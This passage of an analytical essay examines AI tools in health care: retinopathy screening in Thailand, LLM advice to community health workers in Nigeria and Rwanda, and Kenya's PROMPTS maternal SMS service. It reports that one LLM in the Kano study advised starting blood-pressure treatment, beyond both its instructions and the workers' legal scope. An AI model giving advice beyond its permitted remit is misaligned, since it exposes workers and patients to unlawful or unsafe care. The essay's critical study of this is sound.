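This put nurses in an awkward position when they asked patients to join the study. Patients who took part could get a quick answer, but they also ran a substantial risk of an unnecessary journey. A nurse who distrusted the rejections had good reason to discourage patients from joining, especially those who couldn't easily miss work. Beede found that patients cared little whether a person or a machine read their images. They cared more about what the experience would be like.

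The old system also did harm, though it was harder to see. Someone with serious disease could wait weeks for a referral while their sight got worse. A same-day result mattered a great deal to that patient, and even an automatic referral for a poor image could occasionally lead to a diagnosis that a hurried specialist would have missed.

The research team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients the journey but gave the decision back to the distant specialist rather than to the nurse. MIT Technology Review reported that Google was also working with local staff on changes such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

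The rules changed because researchers were on site and saw nurses struggle with them. A clinic that only bought the software would need another way to report such problems, and someone at the ministry or the supplier with the power to respond.

### Accurate software in difficult clinics

The results of the accuracy study appeared two years later in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). The study included 7,651 adults from the national diabetes registry at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, partly while Beede's team was doing its fieldwork. The software graded each patient's images on the spot, and a regional retina specialist then read every image as a safety check. The researchers compared both sets of grades with a reference standard from a separate panel of retina specialists.

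For disease serious enough to threaten sight, the results were:

| | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of patients marked positive who had the disease | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Among 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software would miss about 9 and the specialists about 15. Both would raise about the same number of false alarms. The difference in missed cases is unlikely to be due to chance. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok helped pay for the study, and the researchers excluded people whose serious eye disease was already known. But specialists set the reference standard, which should, if anything, have favoured the specialists being tested.

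This result complicates the case for keeping a human in the loop, because the reviewer was more likely than the software to miss serious disease. A specialist who can cancel referrals will sometimes send home a patient whom the software had correctly identified. Referring anyone whom either of them marks positive would catch more disease, but more healthy people would travel unnecessarily.

These good results are compatible with the trouble in the clinics, because sensitivity and specificity measure how often a grade is right, not how many photographs get no grade, how long the upload takes or whether the patient can afford the bus. Rejecting the hardest images probably contributed to both findings, since it leaves some photographs ungraded but should reduce mistakes on the rest.

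The accuracy study also gives some idea of the burden. The software's recommendations led to 2,412 patients (31.5%) being referred to specialists, who were already scarce in Thailand. That total includes patients with retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

Google's researchers have also tested software that determines when patients return. In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, a model predicted which patients with mild or no disease were most likely to get worse, and four Thai centres scheduled the next round of screening with the highest-risk patients first. This gives the software influence over people it has just cleared, because those with a low predicted risk wait longer.

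### Finding the disease is not enough

Many patients with retinopathy never see an eye doctor. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, the Rajavithi Hospital eye doctor who led the accuracy study, spoke at a 2025 conference of Thailand's Health Systems Research Institute (HSRI). He estimated that screening 100,000 people would find 6,000 with retinopathy, and that fewer than half of them, about 2,700, would go for treatment (HSRI, *สวรส. กับวิจัยยกระดับการแพทย์ไทยด้วย AI ปัญญาประดิษฐ์*, 2025).

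He estimated that the state would save more than 300 million baht a year, assuming that each blind person costs it 100,000 baht a year and that treatment prevents 90% of blindness. Those figures give only about 243 million baht, even if all 2,700 patients would otherwise have gone blind.

He also reported that more patients attended their appointments after AI screening than after screening by staff. This is plausible because the nurse can explain the result and arrange the appointment before the patient leaves. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, similarly reports that patients were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist after AI-supported screening.

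*Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, a trial by the ministry's Department of Medical Services, compared screening by AI with screening by health staff. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2022), lists the main outcomes as attendance after referral and the system's failures, downtime and cost. These outcomes are much closer than accuracy to the nurses' concerns in 2019.

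### Licensed to a Thai company

According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, its sister company Verily obtained a CE mark, the European safety certification, for the software in 2018. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that this clearance also covered Thailand, an example of regulatory reliance. It noted that the European rules focused on accuracy and did not require proof of benefit to patients, so a tool could pass without anyone testing it in a dim room with a slow connection.

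Google announced in October 2024 that it was licensing the model to Perceptra, a Thai medical-imaging company, and to two partners for use in India. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* says the partners will seek local regulatory approval and aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. Google has also worked with the Department of Medical Services, which runs the national screening programme, to prepare for the model's use in public hospitals.

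According to HSRI, Thailand's Food and Drug Administration was still considering Inspectra DR, Perceptra's retinopathy product, in 2025, though it had already registered the company's chest X-ray and mammogram products. Inspectra DR is probably based on Google's model, since Perceptra holds the Thai licence for that model and HSRI links the product to Paisan's work. It is unclear whether the regulator has since registered Inspectra DR.

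Perceptra expects to provide 1 million free screenings in Thailand over ten years, or about 100,000 a year. More than 6 million people in the country have diabetes, so meeting the 60% target would take about 3.6 million screenings a year, and the programme would supply less than 3% of them. In *Google Research at The Check Up* (2026), Hassidim and Chou report more than 1 million screenings to date across India, Thailand and Australia. The screenings are free to patients, but those who are referred still have to get to a hospital.

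On 6 November 2026 the ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer to develop AI retinal screening and expand screening from 2 million to 4 million people, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026). The 2 million probably includes people whose images only human staff have graded. The agreement also promotes access to new medicines, which gives Bayer an interest in how many patients the screening refers.

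The licensing announcements don't specify who will sign off each grade. In the accuracy study, a specialist read every image, but doing that for 4 million people would bring back the bottleneck the software was meant to remove. One possible model is the way a ten-bed hospital on the island of Koh Tao uses Perceptra's chest X-ray software, which 611 Thai hospitals use. In a promotional article published by Bangkokbiznews (2026), the hospital's director says the software reads the X-rays first and doctors recheck only the suspicious ones.

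If eye screening goes the same way, no specialist will see the photographs that the software grades as normal. The accuracy results make that easier to defend than it was in 2018. But a nurse who doubts a normal grade will still need to be able to message a specialist, as some nurses did before they had the software.

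## Nigeria and Rwanda: AI advice for health workers who are not doctors

Unlike the Thai nurses, who could not overrule the eye-screening software, a health worker who gets written advice from an LLM can ignore it. But she may not be legally allowed to follow it, because an LLM can recommend almost any drug or test, and Nigeria and Rwanda let workers with short training use only some of them.

Two studies published early in 2026 tested LLM advice meant for health workers who are not doctors. In Nigeria, physicians who examined the same patients saw little improvement in the workers' care plans with LLM advice. In Rwanda, senior doctors rated LLMs' answers higher than those from local nurses and general practitioners.

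### What the workers may do

Nigeria's primary care relies heavily on community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma. The Federal Ministry of Health's *Task-Shifting and Task-Sharing Policy for Essential Health Care Services in Nigeria* (2014) cites a 2009 survey in which these workers attended 90% of births in primary health centres. Their work is governed by the Community Health Practitioners Registration Board of Nigeria's *National Standing Orders*. The latest version dates from September 2024 and has separate sets for junior workers, extension workers and the more senior community health officers.

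The 2014 policy widened the scope of practice of several kinds of health worker as a temporary measure. It required training, certification and regular supervision by a competent person for the new tasks. The ministry admitted that extension workers who were alone in remote centres were already attempting lifesaving procedures without the training or the legal right to perform them. The government revised the policy in 2018 and 2022, according to Pathfinder International.

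High blood pressure is one example of how unclear the limits are. The 2015 Standing Orders told workers to refer patients with the condition, but Ajisegiri and colleagues interviewed many workers who started patients on nifedipine or amlodipine, two common blood pressure drugs. Some officials insisted that the workers should only screen and refer. Yet in the Hypertension Treatment in Nigeria programme, extension workers diagnose and treat the condition.

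Rwanda's roughly 58,000 community health workers have a much narrower role. They treat malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia in children under five, and only malaria in everyone else, according to the Severe Malaria Observatory's *Rwanda Community-based management of malaria*. Jhpiego, an American health nonprofit, describes one worker whose course on these conditions lasted four days. Another worker told WHO Africa that a health centre seven kilometres away trained him, supplied him and helped with referrals.

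A national algorithm, on paper or in a phone app, guides Rwandan workers through fixed questions to a treatment or a referral. A worker could test the feverish three-year-old for malaria and give the tablets herself, but if she suspected meningitis, she could only refer the child.

### Advice beyond the worker's scope

Abaluck and colleagues give an example of their LLM's advice in Nigeria. An extension worker had planned to give a patient naproxen, a painkiller, for a bad joint. The patient's blood pressure was 163/107, and naproxen can raise it further. The LLM's advice was to check the pressure again and, if it stayed high, to "initiate or adjust antihypertensive therapy" before giving the painkiller.

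The naproxen warning was useful, and the worker could act on it without any new legal power. Starting blood pressure treatment is different because the 2015 Orders called for a referral (the 2024 revision may have changed this). The advice did not mention referral. The researchers instructed the model to act as an attending physician and listed the clinic's tests and treatment rules and the worker's limited examination skills, but did not mention the Standing Orders. They also described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, so the model seems to have exceeded both its instructions and the worker's scope.

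An LLM's suggestion does not widen a health worker's scope of practice, so a worker who prescribed on its advice and harmed the patient would probably have to defend the prescription as her own decision. Referring the patient instead would protect her legally, but the patient might not be able to afford the journey.

The risk is smaller in Rwanda because the health centre controls the worker's supplies, so advice to give a drug outside the programme would probably have no effect. In Nigeria, by contrast, many workers already write prescriptions that go beyond the Orders.

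Developers could limit the LLM to the national protocol, as Ethiopia's health ministry and its partner have done with a tool for community health workers. But PATH argues that Rwanda's fixed questions cause workers to miss some serious cases and refer other patients needlessly, which is the reason for trying an LLM. As a compromise, developers could let the model consider any illness but recommend only what the worker may do: ask another question, run a permitted test, treat within the protocol, or refer.

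### Two clinics in Kano

Abaluck and colleagues ran their study from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. EHA Clinics, which employs one of the researchers, runs both. Twenty-one extension workers saw 660 patients.

Each patient first saw an extension worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. The worker sent the plan to the LLM through the electronic record, read the feedback and could then revise the plan. For ethical reasons, the worker did not treat the patient. Instead, a physician examined the patient independently and provided the care.

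Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even when the physician had not ordered them. After the results came back, the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one she had written after the LLM's advice. Three academic physicians in Kano also reviewed the written records of 59 patients.

This design addresses a limitation of the Kenyan research, in which graders saw only clinicians' written notes. A physician who has met the patient can notice a symptom that the worker never recorded.

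The workers liked the advice. After 95% of visits they reported that it had helped them give better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The other yardsticks were less encouraging:

| Yardstick | Before advice | After advice | Could chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site physicians' ratings** | | | |
| Plans with any treatment error | 64% | 63% | Easily |
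| Plans missing a needed drug | 38% | 36% | Unlikely |
| Tests of little use, per 100 patients | 8 | 10 | Unlikely |
| **Comparison with the physician's own plan** | | | |
| Plans missing a drug the physician chose | 66% | 64% | Possibly |
| **Laboratory results** | | | |
| Malaria test ordered, patient had no malaria | 52% | 48% | Unlikely |
| Anaemia test ordered, patient had no anaemia | 8% | 13% | Unlikely |
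| Urine test ordered, patient had no infection | 7% | 11% | Unlikely |
| Treatment wrong for the test result | 7.4% | 7.0% | Easily |
| **Academic physicians, 59 selected patients** | | | |
| Plans with any treatment error | 63% | 48% | Unlikely |

The on-site physicians judged the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients. For the rest, they preferred the plan written after the advice only slightly more often. The paper's text reports that the share of plans with the most severe expected harm fell by 1.1 percentage points, but its table shows a fall of 0.9 points that was not statistically significant.

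### Where the physicians and the laboratory disagree

The laboratory results show a modest benefit on malaria that is hard to see in the physicians' ratings. After the LLM's advice, workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, and only one of the patients whose tests they dropped had malaria. In that case the LLM's advice was to confirm a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

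But the advice also led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, so the total for the three conditions rose by 12. The physicians rated all the tests together, which would hide an improvement on malaria.

Anaemia is the clearest case where the physicians' decisions are a poor standard. Of 49 patients whose blood tests showed anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four before research staff intervened. The health workers had ordered tests for four before the AI's advice and five after it. Suggestions to test for anaemia usually moved the workers further from the physicians' plans, but the physicians were missing most of the cases.

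The LLM didn't find them either. Only one of the 27 added anaemia tests was positive, although 11% of the patients in the comparison had anaemia. Abaluck and colleagues take this as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy, but the numbers are small. Choosing patients at random would produce one positive or none about a quarter of the time. The added urine tests found one more infection and cost $7.50 in total, at 50 cents each, which many clinics would consider a bargain.

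The academic physicians disagreed with the on-site physicians mainly over high blood pressure. In the same 59 patients, the academic physicians saw far fewer errors after the advice, while the on-site physicians saw no clear change. The academic physicians had more training and may have given more weight to the future risk of a stroke. The on-site physicians may have doubted that a patient who came about a painful joint would keep taking blood pressure tablets. Prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation, because the on-site physicians gave better ratings to plans they believed an LLM had helped with.

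The researchers chose the 59 patients because the physician had rated the worker's first plan as very harmful or seen a large change between the two plans, so the results don't show how often the advice helps in general. They still show that an LLM can look better to someone reviewing written notes than to someone who has met the patient, which is a reason for caution about the improved notes in the Kenyan trial.

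### Could the workers tell good advice from bad?

The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, although the researchers had asked it to be brief. Another model, GPT-5, compared each suggestion with the physician's plan and classified 53% as bringing the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as having no clear effect.

The workers followed about a third of all suggestions. The paper's counts imply that they followed 37% of those that would have brought them closer to the physician's decisions and 34% of those that would have taken them further away, so overall they barely separated good advice from bad. They did better on drugs, where the figures were 52% and 35%, but not on laboratory tests, where they were 48% and 45%. These figures count a useful anaemia test as bad advice if the physician had not ordered one, so they probably understate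 the workers' judgement a little.

The worker also influences the advice through what she records. The researchers tested this by replacing her notes on symptoms and signs with the physician's and asking the LLM again. Its suggestions on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

The results may not carry over to an ordinary public clinic. EHA Clinics already trains its workers in protocols against the overuse of malaria drugs and antibiotics, so a weaker clinic might gain more. Outside the study, the workers would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so most of the plans were for people they would not normally have treated alone. They also faced no patients demanding a particular drug. Newer models should make fewer poor suggestions, which matters a great deal if the workers can't reliably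 reject the poor ones.

### Rwanda: 5,609 questions

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, tested the quality of LLMs' answers without involving patients. They asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, based on typical cases. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers, and five LLMs answered the same questions.

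Six senior doctors then rated a random sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 points, including accuracy, missing information, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. The final sample had 506 questions, 401 translated into English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53. Meditron-70B, an open medical model, scored lowest of the five models, at 3.99. All five beat the local clinicians on every measure, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83. Some of that gap is due to the length of the answers. The clinicians wrote short ones, which scored about 4.0 for avoiding irrelevant material but only about 3.3 for including important information.

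In Kinyarwanda, the scores of four models fell by an average of 0.15 but stayed above the clinicians'. A ministry might want to run its own open model so that no foreign company could change or withdraw it, but Meditron-70B would not have been an option because it produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

An answer from a general practitioner cost $5.43 and one from a nurse $3.80, though Rutunda and colleagues think these consulting fees overstate the normal cost. An LLM's answer cost about a third of a cent in English and slightly more in Kinyarwanda, because the models split Kinyarwanda text into more tokens, the units companies charge for.

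Checking the answers costs much more than generating them. The evaluators received $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking the answer to one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 or so workers would cost more than $13 million a year, compared with about $66,000 for the answers themselves. Checking one answer in a hundred would cost roughly $140,000 a year, but it would measure average quality without catching most mistakes before they reached a patient.

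### What a good answer leaves out

The Rwandan study shows that the models could give good advice when given a complete question. The workers had spent a day learning how to describe a case, and nurses rejected recordings that lacked the information a clinician would need. In practice, a worker treating a sick child may forget to mention a symptom such as a stiff neck. In Kano, the LLM worked from whatever the extension worker had written down, and its advice was much less impressive.

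The study also did not measure whether workers would understand the answers, follow them, or have the drugs and the legal right to do so. It did not test conversation either, because the general practitioners and chatbots each wrote only one reply. A general practitioner on the telephone could have asked about the stiff neck, and a chatbot might have too. Several of the researchers work for PATH or Digital Umuganda, the Rwandan company that built the recording app, and both organisations are helping to develop AI support for these workers.

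In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned another Rwandan trial that would be closer to real care. One hundred community health workers would record 800 real consultations. GPT-4 would read a translated transcript of each and decide whether to refer the patient, and a panel of general practitioners would judge both its decision and the worker's. The workers would never see GPT-4's output, so it could not affect anyone's care.

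Giving the model the whole conversation should reduce the problem of incomplete notes, though the conversation will still lack answers to questions the worker never asks. Referral is a sensible main outcome because every worker is allowed to refer patients. But the trial excludes emergencies, so we would learn little from it about a child with obvious signs of meningitis. PATH expected results in September 2025. Even with good results, it would still be unclear whether workers take the advice, and the Kano study suggests that their not taking it is a large part of the problem.

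### Keeping authority with the worker

Last Mile Health, a nonprofit that supports community health workers in Africa, says these workers and their supervisors must keep authority over decisions. It wants them to learn the limits of AI tools and to override recommendations that conflict with their judgement. It cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, in which 80% already used AI tools and half had received little or no training in them. One in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the AI.

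The Kano workers had the freedom that Last Mile Health wants. The researchers had taught them that the LLM could be wrong and that they should take only advice they agreed with, and they rejected two-thirds of its advice. This is good evidence that workers with short training don't simply follow an LLM's advice. But they rejected good advice almost as often as bad, so the five in six who don't report a lack of confidence may be a greater worry than the one in six who do.

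A programme can't count on workers to report the AI's mistakes, either. The Kano workers reported an error after only 0.5% of visits, though 56% agreed in a later survey that the LLM sometimes made mistakes. They had to write an explanation with each report, which probably discouraged busy workers.

Workers may find it harder to disagree with software that the ministry endorses. Their status is low. In the survey by Ajisegiri and colleagues, 55% gave a lack of respect from other health workers as a reason they might leave the job. But the Standing Orders already carry the government's authority, and workers often depart from them. However, the Orders were on paper, so an absent supervisor could not see what the worker had done.

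That is changing in Nigeria, where the government launched an app in October 2025 that turns the Standing Orders into a decision-support system. All community health practitioners must use it by 2027, according to the Federal Ministry of Information's *FG Launches Automated Standing Orders App for Community Health Workers*. The minister promised "digital audit trails", and The Guardian Nigeria's *FG unveils digital tool to boost primary healthcare delivery* reports that the app will help monitor compliance. The announcements describe a digital version of the Standing Orders, not an LLM.

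Monitoring can change behaviour even when the worker remains formally free to decide, as it did when Penda ranked its clinicians by the alerts they left unresolved. A Nigerian worker who follows the app will usually be following the Orders, which protects her. If the recommended drug is out of stock or the patient refuses to travel, she needs a way to record why she departed from the advice, or the audit trail will show only that she disobeyed. An LLM inside such an app would be harder to contradict than the one in Kano, and more likely to be wrong than digital Orders that experts had checked line by line. Rwanda may be the first to have one, since PATH describes the software in its trial as an enhanced version of the ministry's own app.

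Ethiopia has tried giving an AI tool to supervisors. Community health workers phone a call centre set up by the health ministry and Last Mile Health to describe a difficult case, and a clinical supervisor uses the tool to talk them through it. By March 2026, the service had handled over 6,700 consultations for more than 650 workers. Last Mile Health reports that 90% were resolved, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for, whether or not it was correct.

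This arrangement suits the law better than a chatbot does, because a person with clinical authority gives the advice and can be asked to explain it. The worker can also argue with that person. But Last Mile Health plans to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers so that they no longer depend on call agents. Workers should then get help faster, but they would lose the person best placed to overrule the AI.

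### Protocols, drugs and supervision

Older forms of support have worked well for some of the same illnesses. Rwanda's community health workers used rapid tests and a fixed protocol to manage about half of the country's malaria cases in 2024–25, according to The New Times' *Where the malaria fight begins*.

Nigeria's high blood pressure programme treated more than 90% of over 21,000 registered patients between 2020 and 2023 and controlled the condition in more than half (Ogungbe, 2024). It also ran a revolving fund to keep drugs affordable and in stock. According to *Capacity and site readiness for hypertension control program implementation in Nigeria* (2026), the programme worked even where the only staff were nurses and extension workers.

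These figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how many patients would have improved anyway, and they don't include a cost to compare with an LLM's. But they describe what happened to real patients, which neither LLM study does. The programme also gave workers a drug and permission to prescribe it, both of which they would need to follow the LLM's advice in Kano. In *Stakeholder perspectives to inform adaptation of a hypertension treatment program*, nearly everyone interviewed was comfortable with extension workers treating high blood pressure, provided there was a reliable supply of affordable drugs.

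A protocol covers only the illnesses its writers chose, and training in it can wear off or fail to change habits. The Kano workers had learned their clinics' rules on malaria, yet they ordered a malaria test for 54% of patients in a season when under 3% had the disease. With the LLM's advice they ordered it for 50%, and the physicians ordered it for 24%. Abaluck and colleagues also cite a large Nigerian trial in which posting one extra doctor to a public clinic improved both care and patients' outcomes. That is the strongest result of all, but these workers see the patients because there are too few doctors.

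The workers' complaints suggest where to spend a modest budget. In the survey by Ajisegiri and colleagues, 84% of workers named inadequate training as a barrier to caring for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes, 81% named inadequate equipment, and 52% named inadequate supervision. An LLM could help with training, and perhaps with routine supervision, but it can't replace a glucose meter that is locked in the laboratory at night.

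The workers also wanted to hear back from the hospitals they referred patients to, so that they would know what to do the next time. The referral form has a section for the hospital's reply, but the reply seldom comes. Some workers call the patient instead. Others travel to the hospital to collect the form, and sometimes find that the patient has recovered but the doctor has still not signed it.

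## AI systems that advise patients directly

In Kano and at Ethiopia's call centre, a health worker read the AI's advice before it could affect a patient. When patients use AI on their own phones, no health worker checks the advice, and no licensed person has given it. A clinical officer who wrongly tells a woman to stay at home may have to defend herself before her professional council. Software is not licensed, so a woman who gets the same advice from it can complain only to the organisation that runs it, and she may not know which organisation that is.

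A patient who consults an AI service still has the right to decide whether and when to seek care, and the service has no formal authority over her. But it can have a lot of practical authority, since a reassuring answer late at night may determine whether she travels to hospital. Babyl limited this problem by having a nurse or doctor phone every patient, and India forbids AI to counsel patients.

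PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers run by the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, falls between these two approaches and software working alone. Software answers most questions, and nurses take the ones it marks as urgent or difficult. Williams (2026) reports in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* that the service had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by 20 November 2026.

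### From a text message to a nurse

Jacaranda began in 2017 by sending health advice and appointment reminders. Mothers texted back with questions, and the organisation hired nurses to answer them one by one. It now receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026).

A woman usually enrols at a public clinic, giving her phone number, due date and preferred language. She then receives messages until the baby's first birthday and can text a question at any time (Gavi, *PROMPTS*, 2024). The service works on the most basic phone.

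Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) describes how the software sorted questions at that time. One model placed each message in one of 58 groups. For five broad groups, such as pain and diet, a second model then chose a narrower type, such as leg pain or breast pain, making 176 types in all. Jacaranda trained the models on questions that clinically trained staff had labelled by hand. Many of the questions were in Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English.

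The software also prioritizes messages. Before Jacaranda introduced it, staff answered messages in order of arrival, so a woman with heavy bleeding waited behind people with questions about foods such as avocados. Today the software flags about 7% of messages as possible emergencies and sends them to a separate queue, where a nurse can read the sender's earlier questions and call her.

Jay Patel, Jacaranda's technology director, told NPR that an urgent message "bypasses all AI functionality". AI does not write the reply, but software first classifies messages as urgent or routine. If it labels a woman's emergency as routine, her message may never reach the queue.

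*AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, a story Hamilton wrote for one of Jacaranda's funders, describes a case that went well. Veronicah Nyiva had a severe headache, a fever and bleeding soon after giving birth, and the nearest hospital was two hours away by public transport. She texted PROMPTS, which advised her to go to the hospital, and a nurse later phoned to check that she had received treatment.

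### Who checks the replies

Published accounts differ on how often a person reads a reply before it goes to the mother. One is the service's randomised trial report, *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

| Account | What happens to a question |
|---|---|
| Gavi, March 2024 | Staff review every reply that the software suggests before it goes out |
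| Vatsa and colleagues, February 2025 | The software replies automatically to about 86% and passes the rest to trained clinical staff |
| Hamilton, about 2025 | The software answers about 70% alone, and about a dozen nurses handle the rest |
| NPR, September 2026 | About 7% go straight to a nurse, and 18 nurses monitor, audit and respond |

The last two fit together, because nurses also take questions that are complicated but not urgent. The first two could both be right if "automatically" meant that the software chose the answer and staff approved it. The service can hardly work that way now, because 18 nurses working eight-hour shifts every day and doing nothing else would have about 35 seconds for each of the 15,000 daily questions. Other helpdesk staff could share the work, but it seems more likely that the nurses audit routine answers after the mothers have received them.

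Whether PROMPTS is an autonomous diagnostic agent, as Brown and Yamoah define the term, depends on which replies it sends without a nurse's approval. A reply about a woman's swollen legs that no nurse has approved would fit their definition, but a reply about avocados would not, because it doesn't analyse her symptoms.

Patel told Hamilton that the AI classified the type and urgency of a question with 90–93% accuracy. If that still held at 15,000 questions a day, about 1,000 to 1,500 would be misclassified daily. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as confusing leg pain with back pain. The important number is how many emergencies the software treats as routine, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, raised the same concern with NPR, asking whether anyone would catch such a mistake, and how quickly. Jacaranda could estimate the number of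 missed emergencies by having nurses read a random sample of the messages labelled routine. Researchers recommend similar sampling of people with low scores in tuberculosis screening.

The division of work between nurses and software can also change without any outside decision. In 2024 Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Williams reports that many were repeating a question because the reply was slow. Replies were delayed when the model couldn't answer confidently and passed the question to the helpdesk. Jacaranda trained the model on more topics so it could answer more questions itself, and response times fell. This was a reasonable fix, since a late answer can be dangerous too, but it moved some advice from licensed staff to software.

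Jacaranda tracks the service with a "Health Score" covering enrolment time, consent, message delivery, the share of questions resolved and the speed of transfers between systems. These measures are useful. In Ghana, Jacaranda found that response times had risen from under two seconds to 45 seconds because the software kept retrying incomplete records, a fault that ordinary outage monitors had missed. But none of the five measures whether the advice was correct. The service also asks mothers whether it answered their question, but a woman who was falsely reassured would probably say yes.

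### Between the clinic and the charity

PROMPTS depends on public clinics but is not part of them. Nurses there enrol the women, 24 counties take part, and the Ministry of Health has endorsed the service for national use. Jacaranda employs the helpdesk staff, who can urge a woman to go to hospital but have no authority over the staff who receive her.

Mothers answer text surveys about their care, and Jacaranda sends the combined results to facilities every month and to counties every quarter. Gavi reports that one facility resolved complaints of verbal abuse within a month, and that another got a fence after women said they felt unsafe. The surveys give patients a kind of practical authority that the Kenyan and Thai clinical tools do not. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that LLMs bring a "fundamental change in power", because the mother, rather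 than the health system, now chooses the subject.

Donors provide most of the money. County governments paid about 15% of the cost in 2024, and Gavi lists USAID, which has since closed, among the supporters. The cost has also risen, from 74 cents for each mother's whole time on the service to about $2.50 in a recent estimate that Williams cites, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Nurses add to the cost, so a future funder might give the software a larger share of the questions to save money.

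### The randomised trial

Vatsa and colleagues tested the service at 40 health facilities in eight counties, 37 of them run by the government. They randomly chose half of the facilities and invited pregnant women there to enrol. They recruited 6,139 women in late 2021 and phoned them near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. About 85% of the women at the PROMPTS facilities reported receiving pregnancy messages, compared with 9% at the others.

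| Outcome | Other facilities | PROMPTS facilities |
|---|---|---|
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% |
| Recommended number of postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Arrived within two hours of giving birth | 25% | 22% |
| Had a physical examination at a postnatal visit | 54% | 61% |
| Always put the baby to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% |
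| Sought care for the mother's danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% |
| Sought care for a newborn's danger sign | 22% | 23% |

The researchers combined the results into six groups and found small improvements in all but care for danger signs, where chance could explain the combined difference. That is disappointing, because such advice matters most when it persuades a woman with a serious symptom to travel for care. Only one of the three kinds of danger sign, the mother's own symptoms after birth, showed a clear gain, of about 21 women in every 1,000.

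Other results are less certain than they appear. The main analysis adjusted for differences between the women and between the facilities, and without that adjustment only knowledge and newborn care showed statistically significant gains. The women reported their own behaviour, several of the researchers work for Jacaranda, and the trial was too small to show whether the service prevents deaths or serious illness. The trial also compared the whole service with ordinary care. The scheduled reminders may have produced most of the benefit, in which case the trial provides little evidence about the AI's answers.

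Jacaranda has claimed that PROMPTS makes women 3.51 times more likely to seek care for danger signs. That figure probably comes from an earlier trial of fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities. The larger trial found a much smaller increase, from 14% to 16%, and is the better guide, though the two trials may have used different measures.

The software has also changed since 2022. eHealth Africa, Jacaranda's partner in Nigeria, says the helpdesk is built on a customised LLM. When a system only sorts questions into known types, staff can write and check an answer for each type in advance. An LLM can compose a new reply every time, which should suit unusual questions better but makes the wording harder to check beforehand. The trial doesn't show how women respond to such replies.

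### Chatbots that no ministry chose

A woman with a smartphone can ask the same question of a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which no Kenyan ministry or clinic commissioned. The chatbot has no local helpdesk, and no nurse who can look up her earlier questions and call her. If she describes heavy bleeding and then stops replying, her clinic will not hear about it.

General chatbots can discuss any illness and ask follow-up questions, and they don't require enrolment. In the Rwandan study, LLMs' answers scored higher than local clinicians', but patients who type into a chatbot have no nurse to check that the question is complete.

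J-PAL's *AI for social good*, from a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes a British experiment in which LLMs working alone identified the right condition in 95% of hypothetical cases. Members of the public who used the LLMs identified it in 35% of cases, compared with 47% for those who did not. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses what appears to be the same experiment and reports that people left out details or misread the first answer, while the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms.

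The result is a strong reason not to judge a chatbot by its score on questions that include all the relevant details. It doesn't show that patients in Kenya or Nigeria would be better off without one, because the British comparison group could use whatever sources they normally would, and Kenyan or Nigerian villagers may have much poorer ones. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, but someone with less schooling, writing in a language the model handles poorly, may leave out more.

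Accountability is weaker for chatbots that residents find for themselves than for PROMPTS. County governments that dislike Jacaranda's advice can stop enrolling women or withdraw their share of the funding, but they have neither option with these chatbots. The company that can correct a chatbot's answers is abroad and has no contract with the county's health service.

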